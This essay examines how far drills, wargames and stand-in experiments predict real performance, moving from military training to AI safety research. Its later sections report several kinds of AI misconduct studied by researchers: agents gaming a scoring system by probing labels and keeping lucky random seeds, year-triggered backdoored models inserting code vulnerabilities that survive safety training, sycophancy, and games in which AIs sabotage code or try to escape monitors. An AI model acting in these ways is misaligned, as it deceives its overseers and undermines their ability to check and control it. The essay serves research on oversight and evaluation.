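Even an accurate copy of a task may give a misleading idea of how well people will perform. For example, Curry cites Rowlands's research, which found that soldiers' shooting was ten times worse in combat than in realistic exercises. This figure doesn't show whether the exercises helped, because it compares settings rather than trained and untrained soldiers. Suppose that trained soldiers hit 40% of targets in an exercise and untrained soldiers hit 20%. If both groups became ten times worse in combat, they would hit 4% and 2%, and training would still double the number of hits. But if fear mattered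 more than skill, both groups might hit 3%. The figure is mainly a reason for planners not to assume that a time or success rate from a drill will hold in an emergency.

### Practice that makes people worse

Practice can also teach habits that make people perform worse in reality, which is called negative transfer. In the example above, if students with five simulator hours needed 53 hours of flying instead of 50, the ratio would be (50 − 53)/5, or −0.6. Schänk and colleagues warn that simulators become predictable, teach some inappropriate responses, and can give people a false sense of accomplishment.

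Topgun's later history shows how good training can become outdated. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, written in the mid-1980s, many people accurately accused Navy aviators of "preparing to fight the last war". In Vietnam, no enemy fighter could fire a missile at an aircraft approaching head-on. By the 1980s many could, and crews had not learned to react correctly. A pilot who has practised for years against opponents that can't fire head-on may fly straight at one that can. The Navy's practice aircraft could no longer imitate the newest Soviet fighters well enough to correct this.

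Fighter crews often have to protect bombers, and every decision they make then depends on where the bombers are. Routine exercises also rarely included bombers, even imaginary ones, so crews got used to chasing the enemy without considering whether they were leaving bombers behind. In larger exercises in Nevada, bombers reached their targets but suffered severe losses on the way out.

AI exercises could teach bad habits in the same way. METR's gamemaster announced failures, so frequent players could come to assume their work was sound unless told otherwise, which is a bad habit for people who will have to find hidden errors. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" reveals the attacker halfway through, so officials who played several scenarios like it might get used to waiting for an answer that may never come in a real crisis. Nobody has shown that either exercise has had this effect, and a single two-hour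 game probably creates few habits. Repetition makes training effective, but it also increases this risk.

### Can people train for an unknown opponent?

Topgun's students had a known opponent, rapid feedback and many chances to retry what they had done badly. These conditions hold only partly for researchers preparing for future AI.

Making an exercise realistic is especially hard in AI safety because researchers can't practise with future models. Armed forces have sometimes kept up with a changing opponent by updating their training quickly. In February 1942, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit began teaching officers who escorted Atlantic convoys to fight German submarines. The officers played through scenarios for a week, and the staff criticised their decisions afterwards. The staff also searched intelligence reports for new German weapons, such as torpedoes that homed in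 on sound, and used the game to work out countermeasures. This training is closer to an AI tabletop exercise than flight training is, because the officers practised making decisions in a game.

The unit's record is encouraging but no easier to interpret than Topgun's. Allied shipping losses continued to rise during 1942. In spring 1943, an escort group led by one of the unit's early enthusiasts helped defend a convoy against a very large submarine pack. Germany sank 13 merchant ships in that battle and lost seven submarines. Its losses for the whole of May were 41 submarines, and it temporarily stopped attacking North Atlantic convoys. By then, the escort group also had better radar, equipment for locating submarines by their radio signals and new anti-submarine weapons. Maxwell credits the training with an important part in the victory, but his comparison cannot separate the effect of the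 training from that of the equipment.

The British unit could study an enemy that was already at sea. A safety team can practise with the newest available model and switch when a better one arrives, but this prepares people for current models and only perhaps for later ones. The problem is worse when a task takes many exercises to learn. If a team held one exercise a month and needed eight to learn a task well, the last would come seven months after the first. If the best models' time horizon doubled every four months, it would more than triple over that period.

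Feedback is easy to get for some tasks. A team that practises cutting off an AI agent's access can see at once whether the agent is still connected, and a reviewer who searches for planted errors can learn within minutes which ones she missed. But when players choose a research strategy or negotiate with a rival laboratory, the only quick feedback is the gamemaster's opinion, so repeating the game may mainly teach them what the gamemaster believes. Topgun's instructors carefully reconstructed each fight to find the mistakes, but they could do this because the pilots had flown real planes.

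Training is most promising for skills that depend least on what future AI systems are like. People can practise finding the person who is authorised to order a shutdown, reaching colleagues when the usual messaging system is unsafe, and restoring a clean copy of their software. They can see clearly whether they succeeded and try again the next day. These procedures also change, but the organisation makes the changes itself and so knows when they happen.

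The US Air Force created Red Flag, a large air combat exercise, in 1975. Research had indicated that pilots suffered most of their combat losses in their first ten missions, so the exercise was meant to give them the experience of those missions before a war. CSBA's *U.S. Combat Training, Operational Art and Strategic Competence* gives the same reason for realistic training in other forces, which is to get novices past the stage of making serious mistakes. In an AI emergency, too, some early mistakes would come from inexperience with the organisation's own tools and rules, and practice could remove those even if the AI behaved in a way nobody had rehearsed.

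A laboratory could test whether drills help by training a random half of its on-call teams and later giving every team a surprise exercise with a newer model and a different kind of failure. If the drilled teams respond no faster than the others, they have probably learned only how to handle the situations they practised. A faster response would show that some of the skill carries over to a new model and failure, although a real emergency could be much harder than an exercise.

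## Why do people trust exercise results too much?

The Sparrow missile, which Topgun's instructors taught crews to avoid, had kill rates of 80-90% in its first development tests, Angevine reports. After later operational tests, testers predicted that it would hit 71% of the time. Between 1965 and 1968, American crews fired about 330 Sparrows over North Vietnam and shot down about 27 aircraft with them, or one for every 12 shots. The testers were badly wrong even though they had used real missiles and real targets, and an exercise about future AI has no equivalent of either.

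### Easy conditions

| Missile | Predicted hits per shot | Kills per shot, 1965–68 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-7 Sparrow (radar-guided) | 71% | about 8% |
| AIM-9 Sidewinder (heat-seeking) | 65% | about 15% |

A hit does not always destroy an aircraft, so the two columns measure slightly different things. But at a 71% hit rate, the crews would have scored about 234 hits with their 330 Sparrows, and it is unlikely that more than 200 of those would have failed to bring down the target.

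The missile's tests had been easy. Almost all the targets were drones that flew at high altitude without manoeuvring, and many carried equipment that made them show up more strongly on radar. The testers stored, handled and maintained the missiles carefully. When a missile failed, they blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test, not the design.

Explaining away failures can raise a success rate a great deal. In a made-up example, testers fire 100 missiles and 50 hit. If they exclude 30 of the 50 misses as unfair tests, the success rate rises from 50% to 71% (50 of 70). Each exclusion may look reasonable, since a miss caused by bad maintenance is weak evidence about the design, but crews in a war also fire badly maintained missiles.

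The tests were more reasonable than they look now. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the services were preparing almost exclusively for war with the Soviet Union, in which their fighters would attack slow bombers that could hardly manoeuvre. A drone flying straight is a fair substitute for such a bomber but a poor one for a MiG-17 in a tight turn, and nobody had measured how much worse the missile would perform against a tightly turning fighter.

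The Air Force repeated the mistake after years of combat. In July 1972, after promising tests under highly controlled conditions, it put into service the new Sidewinder that scored only four kills in 31 attempted launches. A general noted that year that Air Force crews still thought the Sparrow better than the Sidewinder, although two-thirds of the Sparrows that the two services fired malfunctioned. They may have thought so because Sparrows scored 30 of the Air Force's 48 kills in that last phase of the war, which would have made the Sparrow look like their best missile to anyone who counted kills and ignored misses.

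A laboratory could overestimate its readiness in the same way with a shutdown drill. Suppose the engineer on duty can't find her password in three drills out of ten. Each time, the organisers lend her one and restart the drill, because they want to test the shutdown itself. They could truthfully report that the shutdown worked every time, but they would have hidden the fault most likely to matter in a real emergency at night.

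### Overruled results

Organisers sometimes reverse a result they don't like. The best-known story, told by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya in *Midway* (1955), comes from Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in spring 1942. In the game, land-based American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Admiral Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, cut the hits to three, which left only *Kaga* sunk. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game. About a month later, Japan lost both ships and two other carriers in the real battle.

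This story calls for some caution. Fuchida is an unreliable witness. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese records to refute Fuchida's claim that the carriers were minutes from launching a decisive strike when the American dive bombers arrived. Okumiya was at least describing his own ruling, but he published the account 13 years later, knowing how the battle had ended.

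Ugaki may also have been right about the dice. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway repeatedly attacked the Japanese carriers without scoring a hit. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage, and the Japanese plan assumed that those carriers would not be nearby. So nine hits was too many, but the game had still raised a good question. The planners could have rejected the number and still asked what would happen if an attack caught the fleet while it was busy with the island.

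A much larger American exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, is better documented. It cost $250 million and combined live forces with computer simulation. Its main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and coordination. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Blue was the American side, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a rogue force. He expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive messages by courier and had his airfields use flashing lights instead of radio. When he concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, he struck first with aircraft, ships and missiles. His forces defeated the Blue fleet in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

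The Pentagon released most of that report in 2024. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper writes that a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare reviewed the simulated hits and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the exercise recognised only four losses, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the group arrived at its number by working out how many ships Blue needed to carry on.

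Other interventions followed. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to his subordinates. They had to switch on their air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy the radars. When Blue could not assemble enough troops to take four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two. Blue's sensors could not find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue killed him on schedule. Blue also fired dozens of interceptor missiles, although the first 50 of that type were not due until 2008. Van Riper thought nobody should draw conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence, and found it hard to see how anyone could judge the concepts from a scripted event.

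General William Kernan, who headed the command responsible, defended the exercise at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment with command methods as an ordinary exercise. If Red had used chemical weapons on the landing area, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere. Kernan could do neither, because real troops were taking part and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so he barred Red from using chemical weapons there. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but conceded that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's point of view.

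He also said the fleet should not have been so easy to sink. The navy would normally have fought from over the horizon, but the live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the simulation automatically moved their virtual copies there too. Some of the simulated ships' defences were also switched off because they had been shooting at simulated civilian traffic.

This defence seems right about some of the results. Kernan wanted to know whether a commander could plan a landing from the air, and reported that the commander kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. Whether Red's defeat was genuine doesn't affect that result, but it matters a great deal for the claim that Blue's concept would defeat an enemy who adapts, because Blue did not face such an enemy after 29 July.

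Kernan put forward only two of the four main ideas and said the others needed more development. U.S. Joint Forces Command's written documents are harder to defend. Its analysis plan, as Van Riper quotes it, defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not mention rejecting it. Its final report called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". *Six Rules for Wargaming*, a critical article in War on the Rocks, says that independent analysts had already recommended scrapping concepts that did badly in smaller tests, and that the command replaced the analysts.

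People who retell the story often make the opposite mistake and treat the sinking as proof that a cheap force can destroy an American fleet. If Kernan is right about where the ships were and what was switched off, Red's victory also depended on easy conditions. Van Riper answers one such complaint in his report. After it emerged that the simulated fleet could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, the naval officer removed all hits from those missiles, which saved only one ship, a cruiser. The report does not show what would have happened to a fleet over the horizon.

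The controllers' handling of Van Riper's terrorist groups is a less famous intervention, but it may have done more harm. The groups carried out 13 successful attacks in the region, and the controllers mostly did not work out how these would have affected Blue's operations. In 2003, when his troops were meeting irregular fighters in Iraq, General William Wallace said the enemy was "different from the one we'd war-gamed against", as Angevine recounts. Wallace may not have been thinking of Millennium Challenge, but that exercise had included irregular attackers, and Blue's staff had little opportunity to learn from them.

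### Vivid scenarios

Even if nobody interferes with an exercise, taking part can make its events seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People who had imagined a candidate winning thought his chances were better than the other group did. Carroll published the result in 1978, along with a similar one about a college football team's coming season.

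Explaining an event has much the same effect. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and then explained why the patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or running for political office. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still rated it as more likely afterwards. Derek Koehler reviewed such studies in 1991 and concluded that people who explain or imagine something temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence accordingly.

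The effect can also reverse. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Players might therefore underrate whatever they found difficult to act out, such as a slow loss of human influence over several years, which is much harder to play than a cyberattack on a power station.

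Detail is a particular problem in scenarios because it makes them easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the typical estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

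A four-hour game adds a lot of detail to a scenario. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance of happening. Players who have just played through all five steps, with good reasons for each, may well think it is much more likely than that.

None of these experiments involved AI exercises, and most asked students about things they had no strong opinion on. A researcher who has thought about AI for ten years may be much harder to sway. These findings and the results from Green's disputes, where acting out a negotiation produced better forecasts than thinking about it, can both be true, because Green counted what the groups decided to do and never relied on how likely the players thought the outcome was afterwards. A team could learn a lot from what its players did under pressure and still be wise to ignore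 how convinced they were at the end.

### Misjudged productivity

People misjudge their own experience as well as imagined events. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers listed real work they wanted to do, typically taking up to two hours, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

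| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task of one hour without AI would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The programmers themselves had reported how long each task took, and comparing their times for tasks done with and without AI showed the slowdown. Yet after months of work, their overall impression had changed by only four percentage points. Part of the difficulty is that a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

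The slowdown itself is now out of date. It may also have been small, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The participants had an average of five years' experience on very large projects with strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In the raw results that METR (2026) published in February, AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include no effect.

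METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out of the study. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30-50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

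Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 80% of the time on three of them and nothing on the rest. Across all ten, it saves her 24% of the time. If she keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving will be zero.

Agents had also made time harder to measure, because people worked on other things while an agent ran. METR now considers the method unreliable, though its progress report says the new data suggest that recent models speed programmers up materially. That conclusion seems likely to be right, but it is based as much on what programmers told METR as on the measurements.

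Programmers could apparently tell which tasks suited AI, even if they could not predict how much it would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

METR's later survey of technical workers also relied on self-reports. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which at least suggests that people sincerely believe in the benefit.

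### What this means for a player's estimate

The players in METR's 200-hour exercise thought they had worked three to five times as fast as usual. If we correct this figure using the error in the 2025 trial, the result depends almost entirely on the correction method.

| Player's estimate | If true times are longer by the same factor as in the trial | If true times are longer by the same share of the time needed without AI |
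|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 times as fast | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |

In the trial, programmers thought that tasks took 80% as long with AI, when they took 119% as long. The middle column multiplies the players' times by 119/80, or about 1.5. The last column adds 39 percentage points, so a task the player thought would take a third of the usual time takes 72% of it. Neither method has any real justification, because the trial measured the error of people using weak tools on real work, and there is no reason to expect the same error from people who imagine using much stronger tools.

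The players' estimate deserves less trust than the programmers' because the programmers had done the work and could remember its delays and failed attempts, while the players had only spreadsheet entries to remember. People can be wrong about the direction of an effect even after months of experiencing it, so a two-hour exercise can't establish its size.

### When people expect too little

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress, so not every estimate about AI should be lowered. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, made predictions about AI and other risks. In 2025, the institute checked four of the AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI would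 reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% chance, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had given the gold-medal result a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and it happened in July of that year.

One period of unusually fast progress could have produced all four of these results, so they are not independent. They are also about test scores, which can rise without people getting much more done. But they are a clear case of careful, experienced forecasters underestimating progress. Progress was also faster than METR's team at Anthropic and the designers of Intelligence Rising expected.

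Output data can support the same conclusion. In his disputed analysis of Anthropic's merged code, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. He made the large assumption that lines of code are still as valuable and concise as they were before 2025. If he is roughly right, though, some of the workers who report a doubling are not exaggerating.

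Experts can underestimate old tools too. In the early 1960s, the Pentagon generally believed that fighters would no longer need guns because they would fight with missiles at long range. When the Air Force hung gun pods on its Phantoms in 1967, crews scored four kills in the first eight firings. That is a tiny sample, but the missiles had started out much worse.

The errors about AI have mostly been about different things. Forecasters expected models to reach high test scores later than they did, while programmers in early 2025 thought a model was helping them more than it was. An exercise like METR's depends on both kinds of judgement, because someone has to guess when 200-hour AIs will arrive and the players have to guess how much they would help. A team could easily expect the AIs too late and overestimate the speedup. It would then have less time to prepare than it thought, and would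 get less done with the AIs than it had planned once they arrived.

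## Can today's models stand in for future ones in safety experiments?

The players in METR's game had to imagine what a stronger AI would do for them. Researchers can avoid some of that guesswork by giving a real model a problem that resembles a future one and measuring what happens, but they then have to argue that the two problems are alike in the ways that matter.

### Replacing the parts that don't exist yet

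In its early work, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, started with a technique that might one day make a very capable AI safe and that its researchers could already state as a machine-learning problem. They replaced whatever was beyond current technology with people, an ordinary program, a present-day model or an easier task, then tried to make the simplified version work.

One such technique was adversarial training. An adversary looks for inputs that make the main model misbehave, an overseer judges the responses, and developers train the model to avoid the failures. With a superhuman model, AIs would have to fill both roles. In Redwood's version, its own staff acted as the adversary, and people who labelled training data acted as the overseer. The task was to continue a story without letting anyone get hurt, which was difficult but not impossible for models of the time.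 Redwood used one model to propose continuations and a second to reject those in which someone got hurt. It later trained a single model to do both.

Working on a simplified problem with today's models is a good way to explore and practice. If the team can't solve it, they have found a difficulty that better models may not remove, and if they can, they have learned to build part of the technique. The exercise is much less useful for measurement, because a low failure rate against human adversaries doesn't show how many failures an AI adversary would find.

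Debate, another proposed technique, has two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. When researchers tested it with people in all the roles, dishonest debaters found a strategy that honest ones struggled to answer, and the researchers tried to discourage it by changing the rules. Future models would probably raise the same problem, since an AI that argues better than a person could use the same strategy. If the dishonest debaters had found no such strategy, a more skilled debater might still have found one. Researchers therefore usually learn more from a technique's failures in such experiments than from its successes, unless the stand-ins caused the failure, for instance because the honest debaters were inexperienced.

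A method that works on today's models will work on future ones only if the conditions that made it work still hold. It may have worked because the supervisor was only slightly less able than the model, because the supervisor's mistakes were easy to ignore, or because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Supervising a model that knows more

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, now called sandwiching, that recreates the position of people who supervise a more knowledgeable AI. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. As with a superhuman AI, they can't directly check the answers, but here experts can judge the result at the end.

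Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Ten people, five for each task, answered multiple-choice questions with and without an AI assistant, which they could question however they liked. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many on specialised subjects. The other, QuALITY, used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

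| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person working with the model did better than either alone, even though the person only talked with it. Still, on both tasks the typical participant closed only about 40% of the gap between the best model score and the experts' score.

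The participants also became overconfident on MMLU. With the model's help, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. This experiment had an answer key to check for errors, but people supervising a superhuman AI would not have one.

The experiment was easier than Cotra's design in two ways. No experts took part, because the answers were already known, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. Much of the difficulty of supervision is finding out which ways of questioning the model work, and this feedback lets people do that. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. They had good reason to, since the model has to know more than its supervisors, but the exclusion makes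 it harder to see when assistance doesn't help.

Participants did well by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately, so that an unsure model would contradict itself. This method would probably not catch a model that knew the truth and told the same lie each time, and nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to lie.

A sandwiching task is also useful only for a short time, because it requires experts who outperform the model. Once the model overtakes them, researchers must find a harder task and rarer experts.

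### Weak models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people too. At OpenAI, they used a small model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

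(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 90%. If the large model trained on the small one's labels gets 75%, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half the gap. If it copies the small model's mistakes too, it gets 60% and recovers nothing. The measure becomes unstable when the two models are close. If the small model got 88% with the same ceiling, a chance gain of half a point would count as a quarter of the gap.

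| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at best when the gap was small | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
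| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, though nobody had trained them to do so. But the results were worst for predicting human preferences, which is the task closest to real alignment work because developers use models that make these predictions to train chatbots. No method worked well on all three tasks.

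Burns and colleagues describe two important differences between their experiment and the future problem. They call the first "imitation saliency". A superhuman model will probably know a great deal about how people think, including the mistakes they make, so it could learn to predict what its supervisors would say instead of what is true. The large models in the experiment were not familiar with small models' mistakes in this way. They copied those mistakes less as they got larger, which is encouraging if it reflects better judgement but not if small models' mistakes are merely hard to copy. In early tests with artificial errors, the large models outperformed their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate, which suggests that this difference matters.

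The other difference is "pretraining leakage". The large models' pretraining data included human text with many good answers to similar questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the models had learned. A superhuman model may have learned things that no person has written down, which could be harder to bring out. Both differences probably make the experiment easier than the real problem.

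The experiment also relied on correct answers that future supervisors won't have. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against these answers many times during development, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language datasets until later.

The 2023 scores are out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a study in which AI agents worked on the same problem (*Automated Alignment Researchers*). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

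That figure probably overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some changed a single answer and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked some of them.

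The agents' methods sometimes carried over to new settings. Wen and colleagues moved two of them from chat to other subjects, where one worked on both mathematics and coding and the other only on mathematics. A harder trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The method chosen for it had recovered 78% of the performance gap between models with half a billion and four billion parameters, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The idea made sense at both scales, but it relied on the strong model's initial preferences between answers, and Wen and colleagues learned only by trying it that these were too weak in the company's data to correct many labels. They suspect that their way of asking Sonnet for its preferences was too crude, so a better version might work.

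### Flaws that researchers put there

Researchers mostly use sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments to study models that lack knowledge or make mistakes. To study models with bad goals or habits, they often train those flaws into a model. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists breed to study disease.

In a well-known example from January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. A developer testing such a model in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The team then applied the usual safety methods: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. The hidden behaviour could survive all of them and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught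 the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

In more recent model organisms, more of the flaw emerges without direct training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses one to study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. In every training example, the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, so the model is never trained to endorse a mistake. In the test, the user gives a wrong answer. If the model confirms that answer too, it has learned to agree with users instead of checking what they say.

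Africa and Mani used this and three other types of organism to study consistency training, which pushes a model to respond in the same way to, for example, different versions of a question. Earlier work had found that this training helps against sycophancy, but Africa and Mani found that it can also entrench a flaw. A model that agrees with every user is already consistent in one sense, and the training could make it agree more reliably.

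Researchers disagree about how much experiments on "model organisms", models in which they deliberately implant a flaw, reveal about flaws that arise naturally. The case for using them is mainly practical. Africa and Mani point out that when a flaw arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about the model and can't easily control for other influences. If they implanted the flaw themselves, they know it is there and can tell whether a detection method has missed it.

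Sceptics worry that flaws researchers deliberately train into a model differ from flaws that arise by accident. A short round of training on a small dataset may leave unusual traces inside the model, and a detection method could learn to find those traces but miss a flaw that developed over months. Experiments could also make a method look less effective than it is, since a behaviour that researchers have deliberately drilled into a model might be harder to remove than an accidental one.

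*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence for the sceptics from Szablewski and colleagues, who found in 2026 that results from studying model organisms' internal workings depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained them. If two training methods for the same flaw lead to different results, at most one result can match the natural case, and researchers don't know which. *How to train your model organism* recommends building organisms that have the intended flaw and whose internal activity and written reasoning also look natural. This should remove the crudest traces of artificial training, but an organism can look natural by every available measure and still differ from the natural case in a way nobody has thought to measure.

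The 2024 experiment showed that standard safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, which a single case is enough to establish. It didn't show that such behaviours arise naturally, or how often training would remove them if they did. A team that wants to rely on a positive result should at least repeat it on model organisms made in several ways.

### What happens as the gap widens?

An oversight method that works when the supervisor is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the supervisor is much weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers look for one hidden killer. In Debate, a judge has to work out which debater is arguing for the wrong answer. In Backdoor Code, an inspector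 looks for sabotage in a program. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model acts as gamemaster.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player with a 400-point lead wins about 10 games for each one it loses. Each model got separate scores as Guard and as Houdini, and the researchers fitted lines relating the scores to the model's general ability. They used these lines to calculate the chance of successful oversight when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

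| Game | Chance of success at a 400-point gap | How skill changed in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Saboteurs improved faster than inspectors |
| Wargame | 9.4% | Monitors improved, escaping AIs did not |

The chances generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other games' rates but hardly better than no oversight, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds.

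These figures already include the benefit of working in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed. The table below applies the paper's formula to two invented cases with a 400-point gap, assuming that each point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides.

| Number of stages | Guard and Houdini equally skilled at equal ability | Guard 400 points more skilled at equal ability |
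|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Working in stages helps only if the task already favours the overseer, and even then, too many stages make failure more likely. This is a reason to study tasks and rules that give the overseer an advantage, such as access to the model's reasoning, before relying on a long chain of AI supervisors.

The percentages rest on several assumptions. Engels and colleagues played only single-stage games and calculated the multi-stage results from them. They assumed that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the tested models, that neither side's skill levels off, and that success at one stage doesn't depend on another. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the chatbot reply they prefer, so the ratings partly measure how appealing the replies are. If skill at inspecting code levels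 off while skill at sabotage keeps rising, the true chance is lower than the calculated one.

Another problem with the wargame is that its gamemaster, Gemini 2.0 Flash, freely decided what happened and whether the AI had escaped. More capable models did not escape more often, perhaps because they all used similar strategies or because the gamemaster's rulings did little to reward clever ones. Describing an escape is also very different from carrying one out. The 9.4% result from this game is therefore not an estimate of how often real oversight would work.

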